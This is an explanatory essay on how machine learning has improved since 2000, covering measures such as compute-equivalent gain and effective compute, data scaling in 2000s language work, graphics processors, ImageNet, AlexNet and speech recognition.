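# How much machine learning has improved since 2000, and what drove the improvement

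## What counts as improvement and how it is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program works out how to do a task from examples, instead of following rules written by a programmer. At the end of the 1990s, one of its commercial successes was reading handwriting. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) described a neural-network system that read several million bank cheques a day. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, together with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers spread along the number line. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the organisations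 that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No single number can measure the improvement between those two systems, because a cheque reader is judged by its error rate and a conjecture is either proved or not. Claims that machine learning has improved a thousandfold or a millionfold usually refer to something narrower, most often the amount of computing needed for a given result.

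### Training and what goes into it

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values. The computer runs the model on some examples, compares the output with the right answers, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more examples. For a cheque reader, an example is a labelled picture of a digit. For a language model, it is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, it learns from chosen examples or by trial and reward.

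Researchers measure the arithmetic used to train a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. The total is the model's training compute. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, gives a low and a high example. The Perceptron Mark I of 1957, which learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, took around 700,000 operations to train. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, or about 3 × 10^19 times as many. More training compute lets developers use a larger model, more examples, or both. Training compute does not include inference compute, which is the arithmetic a trained model does each time it answers.

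Data supplies the examples. In Henshall's illustration, more training text contains more sentences in which "run" follows "home", which gives a language model a better estimate of how often that happens. Algorithms determine how the computer uses arithmetic and examples to set parameter values. They include the design of the model, the rule for adjusting parameters, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. Because a better algorithm can reach the same result with less compute or less data, researchers can express algorithmic improvements in units of computing.

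### Four things people call improvement

Research papers mostly report progress as a higher score on a fixed task, usually a benchmark, which is a set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Language models also have a more basic score, the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, measured on text the model has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, and a perplexity of 10.

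Scores are hard to compare. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) points out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though each is a gain of five points. The first gain cuts the number of errors by a factor of about 500, while the second cuts it by less than half. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. Systems took 15 years to match people on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests.

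Scores on old tasks also leave out progress on tasks that no earlier system could do. Hernandez and Brown suspect that these new capabilities account for more of the progress than the efficiency gains they measured, because older methods would often have needed an impractical amount of computing to match them. Scaling up DQN, a learning program from 2013, until it played Go as well as the later AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. For brute-force search, the factor would be so large that it means little.

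The comparison is easier when an older system has already reached the result, because we can count how much computing later systems need to match it. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that recognised objects in photographs. They trained later designs only until each one matched AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. They also found that the FLOP needed to match the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, fell tenfold in about four years.

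The price of training can fall much faster. Entrants in DawnBench, a contest to train models cheaply, cut the cost of reaching the ResNet-50 accuracy target from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, less than a year after the contest's announcement. This drop reflects better algorithms, but also better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips' capacity. Price is therefore a poor measure of algorithmic progress alone, though it is closer to what a buyer cares about. The price of using a model can change at a different rate, because it depends on inference compute. Hernandez and Brown found that inference efficiency improved at roughly the same pace as training efficiency, with an 18-fold gain in five years at AlexNet's accuracy, but they warn that they had far fewer data points for inference.

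### Compute-equivalent gain

The standard measure of an algorithmic improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of the old method's compute. If the old method uses compute C and the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C). A gain of 5 means that the new method needs one fifth of the compute.

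In the simplest model, a method's capability, measured on a suitable scale, is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, a + b log C. Suppose a new method makes each FLOP as useful as f FLOPs were under the old one, where f is constant. Its capability is then a + b log C + b log f, which is a line parallel to the old one. A developer who switches to the new method can either reach the same capability with 1/f of the compute or use the same compute and gain b log f in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress in both ways.

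If the lines are not parallel, there is no single f. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5, which requires more training. (Both thresholds include an adjustment for the part of the loss that no model can remove.) A scale-dependent innovation is an improvement whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tests for one by comparing the new method with its predecessor at a small and at a large amount of compute, to see whether the advantage stays similar or appears mainly at the large one.

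Measured progress depends on the choice of target accuracy, even when nobody makes a mistake. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) argues that AlexNet's accuracy was low by later standards and that using it as the target tends to understate progress.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a chosen older method. It is the amount of compute the older method would need to match the training run. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate for 2012 to 2018. Over that period, the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and image recognition had become 25 times more efficient, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, since it applies a rate of efficiency improvement from image recognition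 to systems that played Go or translated text.

Training compute is itself a product, because a developer buys it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes out the whole identity:

**effective compute = money spent × FLOP per dollar × compute-equivalent gain**

Money here means what the developer spends on computing for the training run, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add when expressed in logarithms.

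Some researchers quote halving times for the compute a result requires, and others quote yearly factors. If the required compute halves every h months, efficiency grows by a factor of F = 2^(12/h) a year, so h = 12/log₂F.

| Halving time of required compute | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown, image recognition) | 1.7× | 13× |
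| 9 months (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*) | 2.5× | 100× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 180× |
| 6 months | 4× | 1,000× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 100,000× |

With a halving time of 8 months, for example, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. If training compute also grows by a factor of 4 each year, close to the 4.1 that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.8 × 4, or about 11. At that rate it doubles every three and a half months and grows about 1,450-fold in three years. The growth in training compute can itself be divided into cheaper compute and higher spending. If each dollar bought 1.4 times as many FLOP every year, spending would have to rise about 2.9 times a year to supply the rest of the fourfold growth.

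### The narrow and the wide sense of "algorithmic progress"

The identity has no factor for data, which Davidson lists among the framework's limitations. Training compute partly captures the quantity of data, because each additional token requires more arithmetic, but it doesn't capture quality. If a developer removes junk text and reaches the same loss with a third of the FLOP, the improvement is in practice counted in the compute-equivalent gain.

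This is why "algorithmic progress" has two meanings in the literature. In the narrow sense, it covers only better model designs, training methods and training settings. In the wide sense, it also covers better data and anything else, apart from more computing, that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the wide sense, grouping algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter calls the usual name "probably a bit of a misnomer" and prefers "software progress". From here on, "algorithmic progress" has the narrow sense and "software progress" the wide one.

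Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger or better one, shows how much a measured gain can depend on which computing is counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. The apparent compute-equivalent gain of more than 30 leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT would have had nothing to learn from. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, but it does not let the developer of the largest model advance as if it had 30 times the compute.

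Algorithmic progress is also hard to separate from growth in computing. Engineers put a lot of work into keeping chips busy as training runs spread over more of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* observes that if a company trains a bigger model this year and uses the same percentage of its chips' capacity as last year, an outsider will record growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, even though the engineers had to invent a good deal to keep that percentage from falling.

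Differences between estimates matter a lot because yearly factors compound. The same Epoch AI essay cites an estimate of 3 times a year for pretraining alone, and gives its own best guess of around 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Over five years, 3 times a year comes to about 240-fold and 10 times a year to 100,000-fold. The gap is partly due to the estimates covering different parts of training, but thin data and statistical assumptions also contribute.

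### Why the product is not a measure of capability

Effective compute measures what went into training, expressed as the FLOP that older algorithms would have needed, so an 11-fold increase in a year does not make a system 11 times as capable. To estimate the effect on loss, researchers use a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and training compute. In these formulas, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute. Predicting performance on actual tasks from loss is harder still, because a small drop in average loss could reflect slightly better guesses everywhere or a new ability to follow long arguments.

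The multiplication can also go wrong before that step. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each of several improvements separately and multiplied the results, which predicted a 21.7-fold gain over their LSTM. When they tested the improvements together, the gain was 7.9-fold. A compute-equivalent gain measured on small models may likewise be too low or too high for a frontier model (one of the most capable at its date). *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on effective compute, acknowledges this and adds that algorithms may improve faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at producing new ones, a difference that effective compute does not capture. It argues that the concept is still useful enough, which seems fair for tracking the inputs to training but much weaker as a claim about the capabilities of the resulting models.

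Models are also better at some tasks than others. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering alone. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models might still struggle to plan a wedding even when they can settle the hardest questions in mathematics.

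## 2000 to 2009: larger datasets on ordinary processors

In 2000 researchers mostly trained models on the processors of ordinary desktop computers and servers, which limited which methods were practical. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1990s paper by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, had already compared programs for reading handwritten digits by training time, recognition time and memory as well as accuracy.

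### The methods of 2000

Support vector machines and boosting were two of the leading methods. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are, allows the boundary to curve. Boosting trains a series of simple classifiers, each focused on the examples the previous ones got wrong, and adds up their weighted votes.

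Neural networks were small. LeNet, the family of networks used in the 1998 cheque reader, was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. It therefore needed far fewer parameters than a network that connects every pixel to every unit in the next layer.

All of these methods competed on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Many researchers also made extra training examples by shifting, stretching or skewing the images, or by bending the strokes ("elastic" distortion). LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, list dozens of results, including these:

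| Method | Year | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 1998 | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (copy the label of the most similar training images) | 1998 | 5.0% |
| Plain network, 1,000 hidden units | 1998 | 4.5% |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 0.95% |
| Support vector machine, distorted copies | 1998 | 0.8% |
| Boosted LeNet-4, distorted copies | 1998 | 0.7% |
| Support vector machine, distorted copies, straightened digits | 2002 | 0.56% |
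| Plain network, 800 hidden units | 2003 | 1.6% |
| Plain network, 800 hidden units, elastic distortions | 2003 | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network, elastic distortions | 2003 | 0.4% |
| Convolutional network, pretraining without labels, elastic distortions | 2006 | 0.39% |
| Six-layer plain network on a graphics processor, elastic distortions | 2010 | 0.35% |

By 1998, the best support vector machine and the best LeNet differed by only about ten errors on the test images. Boosting's accuracy depended on the classifiers it combined. With rules that each tested one feature, its error rate was still 7.7% in 2009.

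These systems used very little training compute. A plain network with 784 input pixels, 300 hidden units and 10 outputs, one of the smaller ones on the MNIST list, has about 238,000 weights. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per image, with two (a multiplication and an addition) to compute the output and about four to compute the corrections. Twenty passes through the 60,000 images would take about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP. GPT-4's estimated training compute is around 12 trillion times as large.

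Little of that growth came before 2010. According to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), the training compute of milestone systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Doubling every 20 months gives a 64-fold increase in ten years.

For language, the standard tool was the n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it by counting. A trigram model (n = 3) estimates the probability that w follows the words u and v as

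P(w | u, v) = count(u v w) / count(u v).

If "strong black" occurs 50 times in the training text and "coffee" follows it 20 times, the estimated probability that "coffee" comes next is 0.4. Any sequence missing from the text gets a probability of zero, which is usually wrong, so researchers developed "smoothing" methods that move some probability to unseen sequences. *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1999) compared the most widely used methods and examined how the amount of training text affected their relative performance.

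Speech recognisers combined n-gram models with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model treats a recording as the output of a chain of unseen states, such as pieces of speech sounds. Training estimates how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound.

### A thousand times more text

Most research on language compared learning methods on the same small collections of text, typically a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, asked whether the conclusions would hold with much more text. They worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. Before spending time on new algorithms or features, they decided to try training existing methods on more data.

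The task was to fill in a word blanked out of a sentence, choosing from a set that people often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle" or "weather" and "whether". Unusually, nobody had to label the examples, because any well-edited text already contains the right answer.

They collected a billion words from news articles, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other sources, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They then trained four learners on amounts of this text ranging from one million words to the full billion. Three of the learners (winnow, the perceptron and naive Bayes) combined evidence from nearby words and short phrases. The fourth only recorded which word had appeared most often between a given pair of neighbours. They tested all four on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, a source they had left out of the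 training text.

Average accuracy across ten sets of confusable words rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, with no sign of levelling off at a billion words. For "then" and "than", going from a million labelled words to a billion raised accuracy from 96.24% to 98.78%, which cut errors by two thirds. For "among" and "between", the same increase raised accuracy from 81.83% to 90.21%.

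*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, covers five learners, including decision trees. In it, the worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best learner trained on one million. At one million words, then, choosing the best learner over the worst was worth less than a 20-fold increase in text. We can call this a data-equivalent gain, by analogy with the compute-equivalent gain. It is still large, but much smaller than the thousandfold growth in the text.

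The ranking of the programs also changed. The memorising program was among the best when trained on a million words but the worst when trained on a billion. So the choice of program still mattered with a billion words, but experiments on a million words were a poor guide to that choice.

The paper also shows how easily researchers could have missed the benefit of more text. On a chart with a linear scale running up to one million words, winnow's accuracy appears to flatten out. A logarithmic curve always looks like this on a linear scale, because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor.

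More text could not fix every mistake. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that winnow made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a useful word that was missing from the training text, so more text might have helped. In 42%, the nearby words were not enough to determine the right answer, and the program would have needed to analyze the whole sentence better.

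Most tasks also lack free labels, so Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million labelled words and used them to label more text, keeping only the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" peaked at 97.15% with 100 million additional words, then fell to 95.88% with 500 million, below where it had started. Without the agreement filter, it dropped to 76.04%. Banko and Brill estimated that having people check part-of-speech labels on a billion words would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, though software that found the likely errors might reduce this greatly.

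### Translation by counting word sequences

Machine translation had a better supply of free data. A statistical translation system of this period combined a translation model, which scored how well an English sentence matched the foreign one, with a language model, which scored how good the English was. The translation model had to be trained on sentences paired with their translations, but the language model could be trained on English text alone, which the web supplied in enormous amounts.

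Researchers scored the output with BLEU, which compares it with several human translations. BLEU calculates the fraction of the output's single words that occur in the human versions, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four fractions, reduced if the output is too short. Och (2005), in *Statistical Machine Translation*, gives the example "Japan is still the biggest trading partner", with three human versions that word it differently. All of its single words and pairs, four of its five triples and two of its four four-word sequences occur in at least one human version. Its score is therefore (1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 80%.

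Och, who worked at Google, increased the news text used to train the language model of an Arabic-to-English translation system from 75 million to 18 billion words. Each doubling added about half a BLEU point. Doubling the translated text added about 2.5 points, but translated text was far scarcer. Researchers had a little over 150 million words of it for Arabic and English, compared with more than 200 billion words of text on the web.

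By Och's rule of thumb, a difference of less than about one point on a typical test set could be chance, so the half-point gain from one doubling of the news text is not convincing by itself. The accumulated gain of about four points, over nearly eight doublings from 75 million to 18 billion words, is convincing. For comparison, the best research system scored 51% on the 2005 evaluation, some commercial systems scored between 10% and 34%, and Och put human translators at 63%. The rates per doubling are rough, because they imply that quadrupling the translated text would add five points and quadrupling the news text would add one, whereas Och projected three points from each.

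Two years later, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, spread the counting over many of Google's machines and trained on up to two trillion tokens. The largest models contained 300 billion n-grams. The best smoothing methods required a lot of computation at this size, so the researchers introduced a crude one called Stupid Backoff. If the text contains a word sequence, the method uses its raw frequency. If not, it drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a fixed factor. Unlike probabilities, the resulting scores do not add up to one. Yet as the training text grew, Stupid Backoff approached the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a much more sophisticated method. The benefit of the better algorithm shrank with scale, which is the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

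The gains were still logarithmic. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) points out that each further BLEU gain of the same size required doubling the text again.

### How far data explains the decade

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the best-known argument for data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). The paper contrasts physics, where short formulas have succeeded, with language, where even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. It argues that researchers should let programs learn the details from what people have already written instead of looking for an elegant theory.

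In their account, speech recognition and translation advanced quickly because people already transcribe and translate for their own purposes, which leaves large training sets. With enough examples, memorising them works well, and simple models trained on a lot of data beat complex models trained on less. They advised using unlabelled data, which is much more plentiful, and choosing models that can grow in detail as the data grows.

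The article makes an argument rather than reporting a measurement, but work on translation gives it some support. Researchers spent years adding information about grammar and meaning to translation systems, often with good results on small datasets, and Google tested the promising ideas at full scale. According to Saphra and colleagues, none of these ideas lasted, and Google's statistical system was still essentially a table of phrases when it was retired.

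Better methods did matter in other parts of translation. Minimum error rate training, introduced in 2003, adjusted a system's settings directly to raise its BLEU score, and Saphra and colleagues treat it as one of the period's important lessons. Efficient software also mattered. Large commercial systems led the annual rankings for translation into English for years, until an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly in 2013. KenLM, a program for building large n-gram models with limited computing resources, made the win possible.

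MNIST is the clearest example of improvement without a larger dataset, because its training set stayed at 60,000 images. In 1998 a plain network with 1,000 hidden units had an error rate of 4.5%. In 2003 a plain network with 800 units, trained only on the original images, reached 1.6%. Better training choices, including a different measure of error to minimise, cut the mistakes by almost two thirds. Adding elastically distorted copies of the images then lowered the rate to 0.7%. These copies are extra data of a sort, but they add a researcher's knowledge that a slightly bent 7 is still a 7, and training on them takes more computing.

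The claim that larger datasets drove this decade's improvement is therefore well supported for language tasks whose right answers were already in the text, but poorly supported for digit recognition. Even for language, the claim leaves out the computing power needed to process the data. When Google released word counts from a trillion words of text, Franz and Brants (2006) wrote in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that models built from such counts had usually drawn on a few billion words at most. They credited Google's datacenters with making larger models possible.

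N-gram models also suited the processors of the time unusually well. Counting takes a few operations per word, regardless of the model's size. A neural network with a million parameters, small even then, would have needed about six million FLOP for each training example. Simple models with more data won partly because nobody had enough computing power to train the complex ones on the same data.

### Neural networks and graphics processors

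Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, drew the same conclusion from the work of Banko and Brill and of Brants and colleagues. They considered the difficulty of training large models a severe limitation, and thought a network with more parameters or more training examples might do much better. The similar networks they found in papers from the previous few years had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters. They wanted to train one with 100 million, which would have taken several weeks on an ordinary processor.

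Networks with many layers had a further problem. Training sends a correction backwards from the output, and in the networks of the time this signal usually became very weak before it reached the early layers. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues found a way around this by training one layer at a time, without labels. Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one set of units for the input and another, hidden set that learns to represent it. Training works as follows:

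1. Compute the hidden units' values from a real example.
2. Use those values to reconstruct the input, then compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Strengthen each connection in proportion to how often its two units are active together on the real example, and weaken it in proportion to how often they are active together on the reconstruction.

After the first layer had trained on enough examples, its hidden values became the input for the second layer, and so on. Researchers could then train the whole stack for a particular task with a smaller set of labelled examples.

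This gave neural networks a way to use unlabelled data, and other ways of learning features without labels produced measurable gains. On MNIST without distortions, a large convolutional network had an error rate of 0.89% with random features and 0.62% with features learned from unlabelled images. The gain largely disappeared when researchers added elastic distortions. The pretrained network of 2006 made 39 mistakes on the test set, one fewer than a convolutional network of 2003 made without pretraining. In 2010 a plain six-layer network on a graphics processor made 35. Differences this small could easily be chance, but the results suggest that layer-by-layer training was not the only way to make deep networks work.

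It was also slow. Each update depends on the one before, so spreading the examples over many computers helped little. Raina and colleagues instead divided the arithmetic within each update among the 240 small cores of a graphics card, a component designed to draw images on a screen. The main obstacle was moving data onto the card. In one test, multiplying two matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time. The researchers therefore kept all the parameters in the card's memory and sent training examples in large batches.

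For a layer with about 590,000 connections, the graphics card was 12.9 times faster than a dual-core processor running well-optimised code. For a layer with 45 million, it was 72.6 times faster, cutting the time to process a million examples from about 35 hours to 29 minutes. A four-layer network with around 100 million parameters took about a day to train on the card. The speed-up was only about tenfold for networks in which each unit took input from a single patch of the image, because these split the work into many small matrices. Sparse coding, another method, ran 5 to 15 times faster, partly due to a change in the algorithm.

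Training compute would have taken about ten years to grow 72.6-fold at the rate Epoch AI found for the years before 2010. That figure is the largest speed-up in the paper, so the comparison overstates the graphics card's usual advantage. Raina and colleagues also measured only running time, and did not test whether their larger networks recognised images better than small ones.

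## 2010 to 2016: graphics processors, ImageNet and deep networks

To test whether larger networks recognised images better than smaller ones, researchers needed many more labelled photographs than they had. Caltech 101, an early standard collection, typically provided 15 to 30 training images for each of 101 kinds of object. PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest, had 19,737 images in 2010 but only 20 kinds of object.

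### ImageNet and its yearly contest

ImageNet was an attempt to illustrate most English nouns with tens of millions of checked photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team collected and labelled the photographs.

The ImageNet team started from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the meanings in a hierarchy, so that a whippet comes under "dog". For each meaning they queried several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so they also searched for synonyms, added broader terms ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then voted on whether each image showed the object. People agree more easily about cats than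 about Burmese cats, so the team had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category and used the results to decide how much agreement the remaining images needed. An independent group later checked a sample and found 99.7% of the labels correct. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

The contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 categories. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled images for training and had to label at least 100,000 test images. Each image had one official label, even if it showed several things. If an image showed both a strawberry and an apple, a program had no way to determine which was the official label, so the organisers allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

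Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning results up to 2014. The last three rows are the contest's later official results.

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | Convolutional network, 8 layers | 16.4% |
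| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | Convolutional network, 22 layers | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | Convolutional network, 152 layers | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Combination of convolutional networks | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SENet (Momenta and University of Oxford) | Convolutional network | 2.3% |

The organisers changed some categories in 2011 and 2012, so the first three rows are only roughly comparable. The test has been the same since 2012. The training set stayed at about 1.2 million images throughout, so, as with MNIST, a larger dataset cannot explain the fall in error, which leaves better algorithms and more computing as the explanations.

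Russakovsky and colleagues also measured how well people do on the test. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 6.8%. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error of 12.0%. Over a third of the first annotator's mistakes were confusions between similar categories, such as the contest's 120 breeds of dog, and in about another quarter the annotator did not realise that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, which caused none of the annotator's mistakes. The winning error fell below 5.1% in 2015, which means the network did better than one well-practised person on a test that rewards knowing dog breeds. This is weaker evidence about how well it recognises images in general.

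### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Earlier winners had converted each photograph into hand-designed statistics about edges and textures, then trained a support vector machine on those statistics. AlexNet learned directly from the colour values of the pixels. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards.

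OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first counts operations:

**1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP**

As in the estimate for the digit-reading network, the 2 × 3 covers computing both the output and the corrections. The second method starts from the hardware:

**2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP**

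Here 0.33 is the assumed fraction of the cards' peak speed that the training used. The two methods agree closely, which is reassuring because many papers give only enough detail for one of them. By either method, AlexNet took nearly 300,000 times as much compute as the small digit-reading network of 1998 would have needed for twenty passes through MNIST.

Most of AlexNet's components had been used before. LeNet was already convolutional, and in 2009 Raina and colleagues had trained a network with more parameters than AlexNet on a graphics card. According to Epoch AI, researchers trained convolutional networks on graphics cards as early as 2006, and by 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues had built a network with up to nine hidden layers. Their convolutional networks also beat every competitor using traditional techniques in a traffic-sign contest before AlexNet appeared. The clearest novelty was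 dropout, which switches off a random selection of hidden units for each training example. Units therefore cannot depend on particular other units being active, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training images.

The data and the hardware were not enough without the deep network. The runner-up in 2012 used hand-designed features on the same 1.2 million images, and its error was 26.2%, no better than the previous year's winner. In 2011 a team from the University of Amsterdam trained a support vector machine on a graphics card, and its error was 31.0%.

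But the network also needed the data and the hardware. Raina and colleagues had measured a roughly tenfold speed-up from graphics processors for networks whose units look at small patches of an image. At that rate, AlexNet would have taken about two months to train on ordinary processors, which is too long for a team that wants to try several designs. With PASCAL VOC's 20,000 or so images, a network with 60 million parameters would probably have memorised much of its training set, even with dropout.

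If we credit each input with what would have been lost without it, the shares add up to well over 100%. This makes it hard to say what percentage of AlexNet's success came from computing, data or algorithms. The amount of computing required also depended on the design, since later designs matched AlexNet with far fewer FLOP.

Researchers can divide the credit more easily when they change one input at a time. Russakovsky and colleagues did this for object detection, a harder task in which a program must find and outline every object in an image. The winning score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, but the training set had also grown. When the Amsterdam team retrained its 2013 program on the 2014 images, its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3. The team's new program scored 32.0 on the same images. For this team, more data therefore added 3.7 points and the new program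 added another 5.7. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from algorithms. They did not measure the effect of training compute separately, so if the new program used more of it, any resulting gain is included in the 5.7 points.

The fall in error in the ImageNet contest from 16.4% to 3.6% came with a large increase in training compute as well as new designs. By OpenAI's count, a residual network (the design that won in 2015) with about 150 layers took around 10^19 FLOP to train, roughly 20 times as much as AlexNet.

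### Telephone speech

Speech recognition has a longer continuous record. The Switchboard recordings are telephone calls between strangers who discuss an assigned topic, with the hesitations and half-finished sentences of ordinary talk. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

Around 2000 the best speech recognition systems, which used hidden Markov models and n-grams, had a word error rate of roughly 20%. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft used a deep network to judge which speech sounds a recording contained, and cut the error rate from 23.6% to 16.1% with the same 300 hours of training recordings. Their starting error rate was higher than the best result of 2000 because they used a simpler recogniser that did not adapt to each speaker. The drop of about a third is therefore a better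 measure of the deep network's benefit than of the advance in the best available system.

Five years later, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. It also included results for intermediate versions of the system, which we can use to estimate roughly how much different changes contributed. The table shows the error rates for one network design, trained on two amounts of speech and combined with two kinds of language model.

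| Training speech | N-gram language model | Neural language model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| 2,000 hours | 8.6% | 6.6% |

Using nearly seven times as much speech removed 14% of the errors, whether the language model was an n-gram model or a neural one. Replacing the n-gram model with the neural one removed 23% with either amount of speech. Because the two improvements multiply in this case, their contributions can be separated. Combining many different networks then lowered the error rate from 6.6% to 5.8%. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the extra speech removed a larger share of the errors, 23% to 26%.

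Computing contributed to these results in a way the figures don't show, because the larger networks were practical only on graphics cards. One of them took 11.7 seconds to process a second of speech on a 12-core processor, but 0.15 seconds on a graphics card. Training on the 2,000 hours took one to three weeks on many cards, and would have taken months on one. Progress on images also helped directly, since researchers adapted several of the networks from designs that had done well on ImageNet.

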